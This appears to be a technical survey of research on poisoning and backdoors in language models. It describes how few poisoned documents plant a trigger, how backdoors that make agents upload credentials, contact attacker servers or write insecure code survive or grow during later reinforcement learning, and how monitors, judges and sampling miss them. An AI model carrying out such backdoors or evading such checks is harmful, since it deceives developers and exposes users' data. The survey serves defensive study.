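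The other defence uses a separate language model as a judge and gives no reward to any answer it classifies as malicious. It also blocked the phrase and the library, but the false sum spread for about 50 rounds before the honest models unlearned it, and the long solutions still got through. A 14-billion-parameter judge let through about 4% of the answers containing the phrase when it reasoned step by step, but 86% when it gave only a verdict. It also rejected about a quarter of the honest solutions. A larger judge accepted nearly all the honest solutions but let through 37% of those with the phrase. The attackers in these tests did not try to evade either defence, and a real attacker could add text designed to jailbreak the judge.

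## Backdoors planted earlier, and what later reinforcement learning does to them

Later reinforcement learning does not reliably remove a backdoor planted in an earlier training stage. In experiments published since 2024, later training with clean data and rewards cut one jailbreak backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) from over 90% to almost zero, but left several other backdoors about as strong as before. It also raised the frequency of one planted behaviour from at most 0.2% of answers to as much as 98%. Whether the behaviour earns or loses reward explains much of the difference, but not all of it.

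### Early evidence that backdoors persist

Most work on backdoor persistence refers to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned Claude models to misbehave when a trigger appeared. One backdoor made the model insert security vulnerabilities into code. The backdoors survived SFT, RLHF and adversarial training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering.

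The RLHF stage used PPO with a preference model that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that in one configuration the model inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often after this stage than before. Hubinger's team thought this could be noise or a side effect of the model becoming more capable.

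Hubinger's team controlled the fine-tuning that planted these backdoors. An outsider who posts text on the web and hopes developers will scrape it has much less control. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much text such an attacker would need. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more clean data. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

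Souly and colleagues also planted a jailbreak backdoor by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The ASR again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the harmless training data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API gave similar results. In the Llama experiments, each dataset also contained one refusal of an ordinary harmful request for every poisoned example. These experiments therefore show that adding harmless instructions does not weaken a jailbreak backdoor, but they do not test whether a large surplus of refusals would.

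A small amount of poison may be enough to plant a backdoor but not to make it last. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean data, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German faded slowly. They also report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive later fine-tuning. An earlier study they cite, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), found that gibberish backdoors survived SFT and DPO but jailbreak backdoors mostly did not.

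A plausible reason for that difference is that a model fresh from pretraining has not yet learned to refuse, so it will continue a harmful prompt with or without a trigger. A jailbreak backdoor planted at this stage has no visible effect until safety training begins, and it must then persist as an exception to the refusals the model learns.

### Clean preference training against a jailbreak backdoor

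Sanderson and colleagues tested whether a jailbreak backdoor planted during SFT survives the next stage. They used Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The SFT data contained 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those refusals, about 90 examples, gave an ASR above 90%, and the models still refused almost every harmful request when the trigger was absent.

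The researchers then trained the models on unpoisoned harmlessness data from Anthropic. Both DPO and PPO cut the attack success rate to nearly zero in all four models.

Poisoning only the reward model also failed, even when the attacker altered 5% of its training comparisons. A backdoor reached the final PPO model only when the attacker poisoned both the SFT data and the reward model's data. This combination worked on three of the models but failed on the smallest Qwen model, even at a 10% poisoning rate.

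DPO offered less protection when the attacker could poison the preference data. In the smallest Qwen model, poisoning 2% of the preference pairs produced an ASR of 100% without any poisoned SFT data. When a small amount of the SFT data was also poisoned, 1% of the pairs was enough.

Sanderson and colleagues call this pattern the "single-attacker illusion", because a developer who assesses each stage separately would conclude that neither attack on the PPO pipeline works. They also argue that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it, but their two-stage experiments don't show this, because the poisoned PPO run began with a model whose backdoor still worked. The poisoned rewards only had to preserve it.

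A better test of revival put a clean DPO stage between the poisoned SFT and the poisoned PPO. The clean stage largely suppressed the backdoor, and the poisoned rewards did not bring it back. This is encouraging for developers, although a later attack that supplied compliant answers directly, as SFT does, might still revive it.

The combined attack also needed the same trigger in both poisoned stages. When Sanderson and colleagues used one trigger in the SFT data and another in the reward model's data, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect on Llama after PPO. Two attackers working independently would therefore gain little. A developer who uses PPO can make the combined attack harder by getting SFT data and preference comparisons from separate suppliers, since a single dishonest supplier could then poison only one of the two stages.

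### Why Rando and Tramèr's attack worked at 5%

Rando and Tramèr planted a jailbreak backdoor through PPO by poisoning 5% of the preference data, which seems to contradict these results. But they had used the same poisoned conversations for SFT, so their main experiments resemble the combined attack that also worked for Sanderson and colleagues.

Sanderson and colleagues' finding does conflict with a footnote in which Rando and Tramèr say that their attack works even when the SFT data are clean. Both findings could be correct, because the two teams started PPO from different models. Rando and Tramèr's SFT models were trained on the preferred answers in Anthropic's data, and PPO with a clean reward model still made them much less harmful, so some of their sampled answers were probably harmful enough for a poisoned reward model to reinforce. Sanderson and colleagues had trained their models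 on thousands of explicit refusals, so PPO would have had fewer such answers to reinforce.

The teams also used different model families and measured success differently. Rando and Tramèr compared average scores from a clean reward model, while Sanderson and colleagues also counted compliant answers. Neither paper separates the effects of these factors. Guo and colleagues' version of the RLHF attack produced only a weak backdoor, which they attribute to a reward signal too weak to change the model much.

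For an audit, the 5% figure is best read as applying to an attacker who has also poisoned the SFT data. Poisoning the reward model alone failed, but it would be unwise to assume it always will, especially against a model that refuses unreliably to begin with.

### When the planted behaviour earns reward

Clean reinforcement learning had the opposite effect on a behaviour planted by Lai and colleagues, in which the model forwarded questions to an attacker's server. This was not a jailbreak backdoor, but the experiments show that training with clean rewards can bring out a planted behaviour that was almost invisible beforehand.

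Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 contacted the server in 0–0.2% of their answers. Lai and colleagues then trained them with GRPO on clean problems, using an unmodified reward. Afterwards, the models contacted the server in 40–98% of answers to training prompts and 13–30% of answers to held-out ones.

Reinforcement learning also strengthened a version with a trigger. On held-out prompts that contained the trigger, Qwen's rate rose from about 1% to about 30%, while its rate without the trigger stayed at zero. Haiku's rate reached about 73% with the trigger and stayed around 7% without it. In Qwen at least, the stronger backdoor was no easier to find by ordinary testing.

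A little arithmetic shows how such a rare behaviour can take hold. If it has a probability of 0.2%, the chance that it appears at least once in a group of 16 answers is

$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{16} \approx 0.032,$$

or about 3%. Suppose that the server's answer is the only correct one in the group. Its advantage is then $\sqrt{15/1}$, or about 3.9, while each of the wrong answers gets about −0.26. In a run that trains on 32 prompts at a time, the behaviour would appear in about one group per update on average.

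Lai and colleagues used groups of 16 for Haiku's run without a trigger but groups of four for Qwen. At the same starting rate, the behaviour would appear in only 0.8% of groups of four, and a lone success would get an advantage of 1.7. This may help explain why the behaviour began to spread after about 40 steps in Haiku and only after 144 in Qwen, although the two models differ in many other ways.

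The advantage also depends on how hard the problem is. If 12 of the 16 answers are correct, an answer from the server gets an advantage of only 0.58, the same as the correct answers that the model worked out itself. If all 16 are correct, its advantage is zero. The model therefore learns the habit from problems that it often fails to solve without help.

In one Qwen run, accuracy on the training tasks rose from 44% to 97% as the share of answers that used the server rose from 2% to 97%. Lai and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from the server. The run would have looked unusually successful to a developer who watched only accuracy.

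The habit did not spread when the researchers gave the same 600 steps of training to a second checkpoint made with less poison. But it grew in all three repeat runs with Haiku, to between 40% and 65% on training prompts, so the effect does not depend on one lucky run.

Lai and colleagues report that the Qwen model made no server calls during the first 144 steps of training, but also that such calls were earning a higher advantage by about step 80. These findings appear to conflict, because GRPO can calculate an advantage only for an answer the model has produced. The researchers may have rounded the first figure or logged it only at intervals. The discrepancy deserves an explanation because the order of events is their main evidence for how the habit spread, though the basic mechanism follows from how GRPO works.

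### Behaviour that travels with a rewarded answer

A behaviour can grow without being rewarded itself, because GRPO reinforces every token of a successful reply. Lai and colleagues' server attached an example of insecure code to each correct answer. Qwen copied both into its replies, and the checker rewarded those replies for the correct answer.

By the end of training, the share of insecure answers to held-out coding prompts had risen from 6% to 72%. The researchers counted only answers in which the model had not contacted the server, so the model itself had learned to write insecure code. In a control model without the poisoned SFT data, the rate stayed at 2%. In a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model, which had received fewer poisoned examples, the rate rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points.

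When the server attached an advertisement for a brand of 3D printer, Haiku recognised the text as an attempt to make it promote a product and refused to repeat it. Qwen, however, recommended the brand in 68% of its answers to questions about 3D printers, up from 7%. Safety training thus blocked planted content that Haiku could recognise as suspicious, but it did not stop Haiku from contacting the server. Lai and colleagues did not report whether Haiku would have copied the insecure code, which is less conspicuous than an advertisement.

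Guo and colleagues' jailbreak attack relies on the same principle, but it needs poisoned prompts in the reinforcement learning data.

### Rewards that have nothing to do with the backdoor

Most backdoors would neither help nor hinder a model on its later training tasks. Three studies from October and November 2026 tested such backdoors in agents, which are models that use tools and run commands, but none of the backdoors was a jailbreak.

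Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor that made software-engineering agents upload a file of credentials when a trigger appeared in the code they were reading. The backdoor worked every time at first. Clean SFT then reduced the ASR to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model. After that, GRPO on clean programming tasks hardly changed the ASR.

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who runs the clean reinforcement learning before releasing the model. Planting the backdoor by SFT made coding agents worse at ordinary tasks. A short GRPO run then repaired much of the damage and left the backdoor almost unchanged.

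In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor much earlier, during pretraining. They trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then applied clean SFT, DPO and GRPO. The backdoor made the finished agent download and run an attacker's script. One version used a rare string as its trigger, and the other used ordinary text that can appear in file paths.

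The table compares the ASR immediately before and after GRPO, with the trigger present.

| Study | Model size | ASR before GRPO | ASR after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | 3B | 8% | 7% |
| Zhan and colleagues | 7B | 20% | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues | 30B | 7% | 8% |
| Syros and colleagues | 4B | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Syros and colleagues | 9B | 84.1% | 83.8% |
| Hu and colleagues, ordinary trigger | 4B | 91.3% | 92.7% |
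| Hu and colleagues, rare trigger | 4B | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt and counted a success if any one contained the malicious command, so their figures are not comparable with the others. A backdoor that produced the command in 8% of answers to every prompt would score about 93%. This measure suits an attacker who gets many attempts, but it makes the backdoor look stronger than sampling one answer would.

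Each study is also a limited test of whether reinforcement learning can remove a backdoor. Syros and colleagues ran GRPO for only 12 steps on the smaller model and 22 on the larger one. Zhan and colleagues ran 150 steps, but their 30-billion-parameter model solved slightly fewer test problems afterwards, so the training may not have changed it much. In another of their tests, that model's ASR rose from 6% to 12%. With 100 test inputs, this is six more successes, which could easily be chance. Zhan and colleagues say it is unclear whether such increases can be reproduced.

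Still, the three studies agree. Zhan and colleagues add that *Malice in Agentland* (2025) found the same with agents that browse websites and serve customers, where GRPO improved performance on ordinary tasks but left the ASR essentially unchanged.

An attacker can also prepare a backdoor to survive later training. Zhan and colleagues gave their backdoored models extra training before release so that clean SFT would erode the backdoor less. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's final ASR from 20% to 76%, with no loss of performance compared with the ordinary backdoored version. Tests on simple backdoors may therefore underestimate how much of a backdoor survives when the attacker has planned for further training.

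### How much poison a lasting backdoor needs

In their smallest test, Hu and colleagues used 2,500 short poisoned documents with the rare trigger. These came to about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 longer documents. Even with 32 attempts at each prompt, the finished agent produced the malicious command on 1.4% of prompts with the trigger, and never without it. With 200 times as much poison, the figure rose to 20%.

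Each dose was tested in only one run, and a dose 20 times larger than the smallest gave a lower rate (0.8%), so the exact numbers are unreliable. The results still suggest that a backdoor needs much more poison to survive the whole training process than to work only at the end of pretraining.

Backdoors often persisted more strongly in larger models. With Hu and colleagues' ordinary trigger, the final ASR was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Only Sanderson and colleagues' smallest model resisted their combined attack. But Zhan and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model kept less of its backdoor after SFT than their 7-billion-parameter model, so size alone does not determine how much of a backdoor survives.

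### Does reward explain the different outcomes?

Lai and colleagues offer an explanation for many of these results. Reinforcement learning strengthens a planted behaviour if it earns more reward than the alternatives and suppresses it if it earns less. If the behaviour doesn't affect the reward, nothing in the reward favours strengthening it, and training may leave it as it was.

A simple model makes the prediction more exact. Suppose that a language model shows the planted behaviour with probability $p$, and that its average reward is $r_b$ when it does and $r_o$ when it does not. Write $p = \sigma(\theta)$, so that raising $\theta$ makes the behaviour more likely. The expected reward then changes with $\theta$ at the rate

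$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\big[p\,r_b + (1-p)\,r_o\big] = p(1-p)(r_b - r_o).$$

The difference in reward sets the direction of the change, and $p(1-p)$ affects its speed. This factor makes the change about 125 times slower at a probability of 0.2% than at 50%. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which narrows the gap to roughly 11 times when the behaviour is the only source of correct answers. A rare behaviour should therefore spread slowly at first and then quickly, as it did in Lai and colleagues' runs. A more weakly seeded behaviour might still be rare when training ends.

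The formula also shows why honest rewards can fail to remove a backdoor even when they would penalise the behaviour it triggers. If the trigger never appears in the training prompts, the model never shows that behaviour during training, so $p$ is zero and there is nothing to penalise. This fits the results for agents, and it could explain why PPO did not remove the code backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*.

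It does not explain Sanderson and colleagues' main result. Their clean preference data contained no poisoned prompts either, so PPO never penalised answers to prompts with the trigger, yet the jailbreak backdoor disappeared. The most likely reason is that learning to refuse ordinary harmful requests also taught the model to refuse the same kinds of request with the trigger attached.

Zhan and colleagues give a formula for this sort of carry-over, which they derived for SFT. Let $L_b$ be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the backdoor is strong. Let $g_b$ be the gradient of that loss and $g_c$ the gradient of the loss on clean data. After one small training step of size $\eta$, the backdoor's loss changes by approximately

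$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\, g_b \cdot g_c.$$

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, clean training weakens the backdoor even though the trigger never appears. If they are unrelated, clean training has little effect on the backdoor, and if they point the same way, it strengthens it. The approximation holds only for small steps, and Zhan and colleagues warn that it does not predict the effects of reinforcement learning.

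Even so, it suggests why the content of the training matters. Training a model to refuse harmful requests directly opposes a jailbreak backdoor, but has much less to do with a backdoor that runs a command during a routine task. Two comparisons support this. Sanderson and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both ran DPO on Anthropic's harmlessness preferences. This removed the jailbreak backdoor in the first study, but in the second it only lowered the ASR of the command backdoor with the ordinary trigger from 92.0% to 91.3%. The two teams used different models and planted their backdoors at different stages, so this is not a controlled test. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* comes closer to one because it compared gibberish and jailbreak backdoors within a single study.

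A backdoor's initial strength also affects how well it survives later training. When Zhan and colleagues varied this strength and kept the gradient overlap roughly constant, the weakest backdoors had an ASR of 23% after clean SFT and the strongest up to 95%. A jailbreak backdoor trained more thoroughly than Sanderson and colleagues' might therefore survive clean preference training.

None of these experiments tested whether a jailbreak backdoor survives clean GRPO on mathematics or code. If the explanation is right, the backdoor should mostly survive, because the checker would not penalise it and the model would not learn refusal from the problems. A reward for helpfulness could even strengthen the backdoor if the trigger appeared in the training prompts and the reward model scored compliance higher than refusal. Both predictions can be tested on small models with little compute.

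The order of the training stages affects how much they should reassure a developer. Safety preference training that comes after the suspect data has a fair chance of removing a jailbreak backdoor, provided that the preference data are clean. If a mathematics or coding run comes last, the developer should test the model again afterwards, because the habit that Lai and colleagues planted was almost undetectable until that stage.

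## Checking training data and monitoring the run

A developer can look for signs of a backdoor in the training data, in the answers the model writes during the run, and in checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning (RL). Most of these checks are based on how the attacks work, and there is little evidence that the checks succeed. The best-tested check inspects an agent's tool calls, so it would miss a jailbreak backdoor that acts only through text.

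| Check | Attack route it addresses | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Record the source of all data and weights | Any poisoned supply | No direct test in the experiments described so far |
| Have different people write prompts and label answers | A lone labeller who adds a trigger and a false label | A suggestion without a test |
| Label a sample again | False preference labels | Indirect, from known rates of disagreement |
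| Look for prompts that join unrelated tasks | Poisoned RLVR prompts | A deduction from the attack's design |
| Keep a trusted reward model | False labels, a tampered reward | Works as a research measurement, but not tested as an alarm |
| Log tool calls and network access | Backdoors that act through tools | One monitor caught every hidden call of a single kind |
| Test checkpoints before and after RL | Backdoors that RL strengthens | Direct measurements, if the test triggers the behaviour |

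### Records and separate roles

A record of where each example came from is useful once another check has found a problem, though it does not reveal a backdoor by itself. A developer who found one of the 212 poisoned conversations that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model would still have to find the other 211. If the record links each conversation to a labeller, a supplier and a delivery date, the developer can remove everything from the same source and train again. The attacker must not be able to edit the record.

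Rando and Tramèr suggest having different people write prompts and label answers, but did not test this. It would hinder a lone attacker, and a rough calculation suggests it would also hinder a small conspiracy. Suppose two of 40 labellers work together, and the developer assigns each prompt at random to someone other than its writer. On average, only one in 39 of the prompts either one writes would reach the other. Honest people would label the rest, and their labels would teach the reward model to prefer safe answers even when the trigger is present.

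The split does not stop an annotator who changes only labels. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calls this arguably the most realistic kind of malicious annotator. They can't insert a secret word, but they could falsify the labels on prompts that happen to share some feature. Random assignment limits this too, because honest labellers will see most of the prompts with that feature.

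### Labelling a sample again

A few false labels in a random sample would be hard to tell apart from honest disagreement, but relabelling is more informative when the developer groups the results by labeller. Suppose a second person relabels 100 comparisons from each labeller, and honest people disagree 27% of the time, as they did in the InstructGPT project. An honest labeller would have about 27 disagreements, and usually between 18 and 36. A labeller who reversed every label would have about 73, which would be easy to spot. One who reversed only a tenth of their labels would have about 32, which is well within the normal range.

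An attacker can therefore hide by working slowly or using many accounts. Having to do so makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. A developer who collects ratings from anonymous users may also have too few from each person to compare.

Automatic filters for preference data may not stop deliberate poisoning. *SAFER* (2025) lists several filters that rely on rules of thumb or on combining models, but it also cites earlier work in which attackers got past conventional defences by reversing just 0.3% of the labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* notes that robust methods for training on a fixed preference dataset have mostly addressed random mistakes rather than deliberate ones.

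*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested statistical detectors on poisoned preference pairs for image generators. In at least one case, a detector caught fewer poisoned pairs than random flagging would have. The result may not carry over to text, but it illustrates why detection is difficult. These detectors look for unusual examples, and an attacker can choose examples that look ordinary.

### Why filtering for harmful text is not enough

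Safety data contains harmful prompts by design, so removing all harmful text would also remove the safety training. A poisoned comparison may differ from a clean one only in the trigger and the label, so a filter for harmful text would treat the two alike.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data could pass a screening monitor and still make a small research model misaligned.

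Checking each dataset separately can also miss poisoned data that has little effect by itself. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that such data can create a backdoor once a developer mixes it with clean data. In their main experiment, they told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that contained a particular first name. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German.

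Next they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, without the instruction about German. The new model answered in German on 72% of the prompts that contained the name and on none of the others. Extra training did not explain the change, because the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect. Even with 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the model answered in German at most 4% of the time.

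Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always appear together, so the language model could link the hidden trait to either one. Without clean data, it links the trait mainly to the task, and the trait does not show up in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task rule out that link and leave the name as the explanation. The regression model predicts that a prompt with the trigger will bring out a share $L$ of the trait:

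$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values ($a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$), 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data give an $L$ of 0.03. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples raises $L$ to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

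The effect does not require the two models to share starting weights, although the number-list experiment does. It also appeared when the poisoned answers were old-fashioned bird names from a book. Training on these names can make a model write as if it were the 19th century. Adding modern bird names raised the rate of 19th-century-style answers from 8.1% to 71.9% when the trigger was present.

A third experiment tested for something closer to a safety failure. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading under a system prompt that asked it to do so. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before this training. When the examples made up 20% of a mixture with ordinary answers, the rate was 15.7% under that prompt and 4.5% under a normal one.

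These experiments used SFT on small models, with no RL, and none of the backdoors switched off refusals. The effect needs a minimum amount of poison, about 500 examples in the German test on Qwen. But the results are a good reason not to judge a dataset safe after training a test model on it alone. The developer should also train a test model on the mixture that the real run will use, and compare it with a model trained on the same mixture without the suspect dataset.

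Clarke and colleagues propose removing or standardising features that reveal an example's source, such as templates and tags, before mixing datasets. They did not test this as a defence, but they found that deleting the names from all the examples eliminated the German answers in all nine settings they tried, including some where the rate of German answers had exceeded 90%. To use this defence, a developer would first have to recognise the feature. It is easiest to apply to accidental triggers, which could arise when a developer trains one model on the outputs of several specialists and each specialist's data has its own format.

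### Prompts that join unrelated tasks

Harmful text is much easier to spot in a set of mathematics problems, which should contain none. Each of Guo and colleagues' poisoned prompts combines a problem that the checker can mark and a harmful request that it does not mark. A developer can have a language model list the separate tasks in every prompt and flag any prompt in which the checker marks only some of them. If this screen wrongly flagged 5% of a set of 8,000 problems, people would have to read only about 400 clean prompts, plus any poisoned ones it found. Training sets for agents are harder to screen because legitimate assignments often combine several tasks.

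Checking the model's answers during training gives a second chance to catch the attack. If 200 of 8,200 prompts are poisoned, a random sample of 409 answers would include about ten answers to poisoned prompts. Once the model begins to comply, a safety classifier could flag some of these, provided it is given each answer in full. The strongest warning would be harmful answers that earn higher rewards than refusals to the same prompt, a difference that average reward does not show.

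### A trusted reward model

A developer can compare the reward model in use with one trained on data that the attacker could not reach. This addresses both false labels and tampering with the reward. Rando and Tramèr used such a model to measure the damage to their chat models, but they did not test whether a developer who did not know the trigger could use one to detect an attack.

Checking labels against a clean reward model would be a poor way to find individual reversed comparisons. The clean 7B reward model agreed with the original labels about 73% of the time, so it would flag about 73% of reversed labels but also about 27% of unaltered ones. In a dataset of 42,500 labels with 212 reversed, it would flag around 155 reversed labels and more than 11,000 unaltered ones.

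Grouping the disputes by words the prompts share could solve this problem. The clean model would dispute about 155 labels among the 212 conversations that contain the trigger, compared with about 57 for an ordinary word that appeared equally often. A gap that large would stand out even in a search through many thousands of words. This is only a calculation, and it assumes a fixed trigger word, whereas a trigger such as an angry tone has no single word to group by.

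During the run, the developer can also score the model's answers with both the run's reward model and the trusted one. Answers that the first scores high and the second scores low are worth inspecting. The comparison works best if the developer stores the prompts and groups the answers by topic.

### Reading transcripts and watching tool calls

Lai and colleagues tested whether existing tools would detect a model that forwards questions to an attacker's server, a behaviour that grew during clean RL. They ran Llama Guard 3, a classifier for unsafe text, on 409 transcripts, a 1% sample from a training run with Claude Haiku 4.5. It flagged 13 transcripts, none of which contained a call to the server. The researchers then used Claude Haiku as an auditor and repeatedly refined its instructions. In a 1% spot-check, the best version flagged 22 transcripts, one of them correctly.

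Both tools raised many false alarms. Lai and colleagues do not report how many unauthorised tool calls the samples contained, so it is unclear how many the tools missed. Llama Guard checks for toxic and harmful content, so it was unlikely to recognise an unauthorised tool call. It would be better suited to a jailbreak backdoor, whose answers contain harmful text.

The auditor's result is more surprising. Lai and colleagues think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably catch the backdoor, but in their final instructions they had already told the auditor to flag requests to outside addresses that were not part of the task. They had also told it to accept tools provided with the task, which may have made it unclear which requests to flag.

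A simple rule would probably have worked better in this case. The training tasks were mostly questions with known answers, and none required an outside server. Blocking all outgoing connections would have stopped the attack, and logging them would have exposed it. Developers could limit agents that need the internet to a list of permitted addresses. Blocking is safer than logging alone, because the server may have received much of the training data by the time the calls become frequent enough to notice.

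The ROME and "goblin" episodes that Lai and colleagues recount show why it helps to monitor more than one signal. Training-run monitoring missed both problems. A firewall detected ROME's hidden connection, but only checking the model's output could have found the goblins.

The best results come from a monitor that inspects each tool call before it runs. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to upload a user's credentials once the date in the system prompt reached a chosen year. The agents did so on at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger. With the most predictable sampling, their replies never mentioned the upload, so a developer who read only the replies would have missed it.

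The monitor has two stages. A small classifier, trained on 11,671 other tool calls, rates each call as safe, a warning or critical. A language model then reads the conversation around each critical call and judges whether the user's request justifies it. The researchers tested several versions on 10,007 calls:

| Monitor | Hidden calls caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
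| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With gpt-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The smallest judge cleared two malicious calls that the classifier had flagged, so adding a weak second stage can make a monitor worse. Every hidden call in the test carried the same payload, so the 100% figures show that the monitor detected one kind of theft in many different conversations, but not that it would detect other kinds. Pallakonda and colleagues designed the monitor for deployed agents and did not test it during an RL run.

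Their monitor's figures and those for Lai and colleagues' auditor measure different things, so they don't show that the monitor was far more accurate. A monitor that wrongly flags 1.73% of legitimate calls will still produce mostly false alarms if malicious calls are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 calls are malicious and the monitor catches them all. It would also flag about 173 legitimate calls, so only about 5% of its alarms would be correct, close to the auditor's one in 22. Developers can make alarms easier to review by grouping them by destination, because calls from a planted backdoor may all go to the same address, while false alarms are likely to be more scattered.

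### How much a random sample can find

Even a perfect reviewer can't find a case that is not in the sample. Suppose that 0.1% of transcripts contain the trigger and that the backdoor fires in 73% of those, the rate that Lai and colleagues measured in Haiku on test prompts after RL. The planted behaviour then appears in 0.073% of all transcripts, and the chance that a random sample of 409 includes at least one case is

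$$1 - (1 - 0.001 \times 0.73)^{409} \approx 0.26.$$

A reviewer who read the 409 transcripts would have a 74% chance of seeing no cases of the behaviour, and would need to read about 4,100 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the 409 are a 1% sample, the full run contains about 40,900 transcripts, of which about 30 would show the behaviour. An automatic check of every transcript is therefore much better than a person reading a few hundred, if the check can recognise the behaviour.

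The chance of catching a backdoor also depends on when transcripts are sampled. If the backdoor fires only 1% of the time when the trigger is present, roughly the starting rate for Lai and colleagues' Qwen model, the same sample has about a 0.4% chance of including an example of it firing. Transcripts from late in the run are more likely to reveal a behaviour that RL is strengthening, but by then the model has already learned it.

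### Testing checkpoints before and after RL

A clean test result before RL is weak evidence about the model that RL produces. Lai and colleagues planted one habit without a trigger. At the rates they measured, 20 new test prompts would have had at most a 4% chance of revealing this habit before the run, and about a 94% chance or better afterwards.

When a backdoor had a trigger, ordinary prompts could expose it only if it sometimes fired without that trigger. After RL, Haiku's backdoor sometimes did, so 50 ordinary prompts would probably have exposed it, but no number of them would have exposed Qwen's because it never fired without the trigger.

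Hu and colleagues found a similar problem at an earlier stage. The backdoor they planted during pretraining was weak at first, because the model had not yet learned the chat format, and it emerged only after clean SFT. Capability tests did not reveal the backdoor, since after GRPO the poisoned 4-billion-parameter agents chose the correct first part of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for a clean agent.

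Developers should run the same safety tests, with the same judge and sampling settings, after every stage that changes the weights, and keep a checkpoint from each stage. If someone later discovers the trigger, the developer can try it on each checkpoint to see when the behaviour first appeared or grew stronger. This narrows the search for the backdoor's source, although the backdoor may have entered the model at an earlier stage than the one where it first becomes visible.

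## Measuring whether a backdoor works

Testing a backdoor with a known trigger, whether the auditor planted it or someone discovered it, requires measuring both the suspect model and a clean model, each with and without the trigger. Published studies often omit one of these four measurements. The choice of classifier to judge the responses matters about as much, since the same model's attack success rate (ASR) can be 45% under one reasonable classifier and 91% under another.

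### The four conditions

The auditor sends the same harmful requests to the clean model and the suspect model, first unchanged and then with the trigger added, and keeps the chat template, sampling settings, number of attempts and judge the same throughout. The clean model's compliance rate with the trigger shows how well the trigger's wording works as an ordinary jailbreak prompt, and the suspect model's rate without the trigger shows whether it still refuses harmful requests normally.

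Guo and colleagues reported three of the four for Qwen2.5-7B on the 100 requests in the JailbreakBench test set, using three judges. The third judge scores each answer out of 100, based partly on how specific it is.

| Condition | JailbreakBench judge | HarmBench classifier | StrongREJECT-style score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 2% | 13% | 6.4 |
| Original model, trigger text added | 18% | 10% | 8.8 |
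| Poisoned model, no trigger | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Poisoned model, trigger added | 59% | 49% | 30.5 |
| Original model, PAIR jailbreak | 49% | 52% | 33.6 |

Of the 57-point rise from 2% to 59%, the poisoned training accounts for 41 points. The other 16 come from the wording of the trigger alone, which is a long set of instructions. Someone who saw only the 2% and the 59% would credit the backdoor with all 57. The study's main results seem to have the same problem. The original model's ASR of 13.9% is almost exactly its average without the trigger on three test sets. With the trigger text added, that average is 23.5%, which is a fairer figure to compare with the poisoned model's.

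Two of the three judges scored PAIR, a jailbreak method that needs no access to training, slightly above the backdoor. The backdoor is more convenient because the attacker can reuse one fixed text instead of running a new search for every request, but on this test it gave an attacker little more than an outsider could already get.

The missing row matters too. Write $S$ for the suspect model's rate and $C$ for the clean model's, with subscripts for the trigger being present ($t$) or absent ($0$). The part of the change that depends on the trigger is

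$$B = (S_t - S_0) - (C_t - C_0).$$

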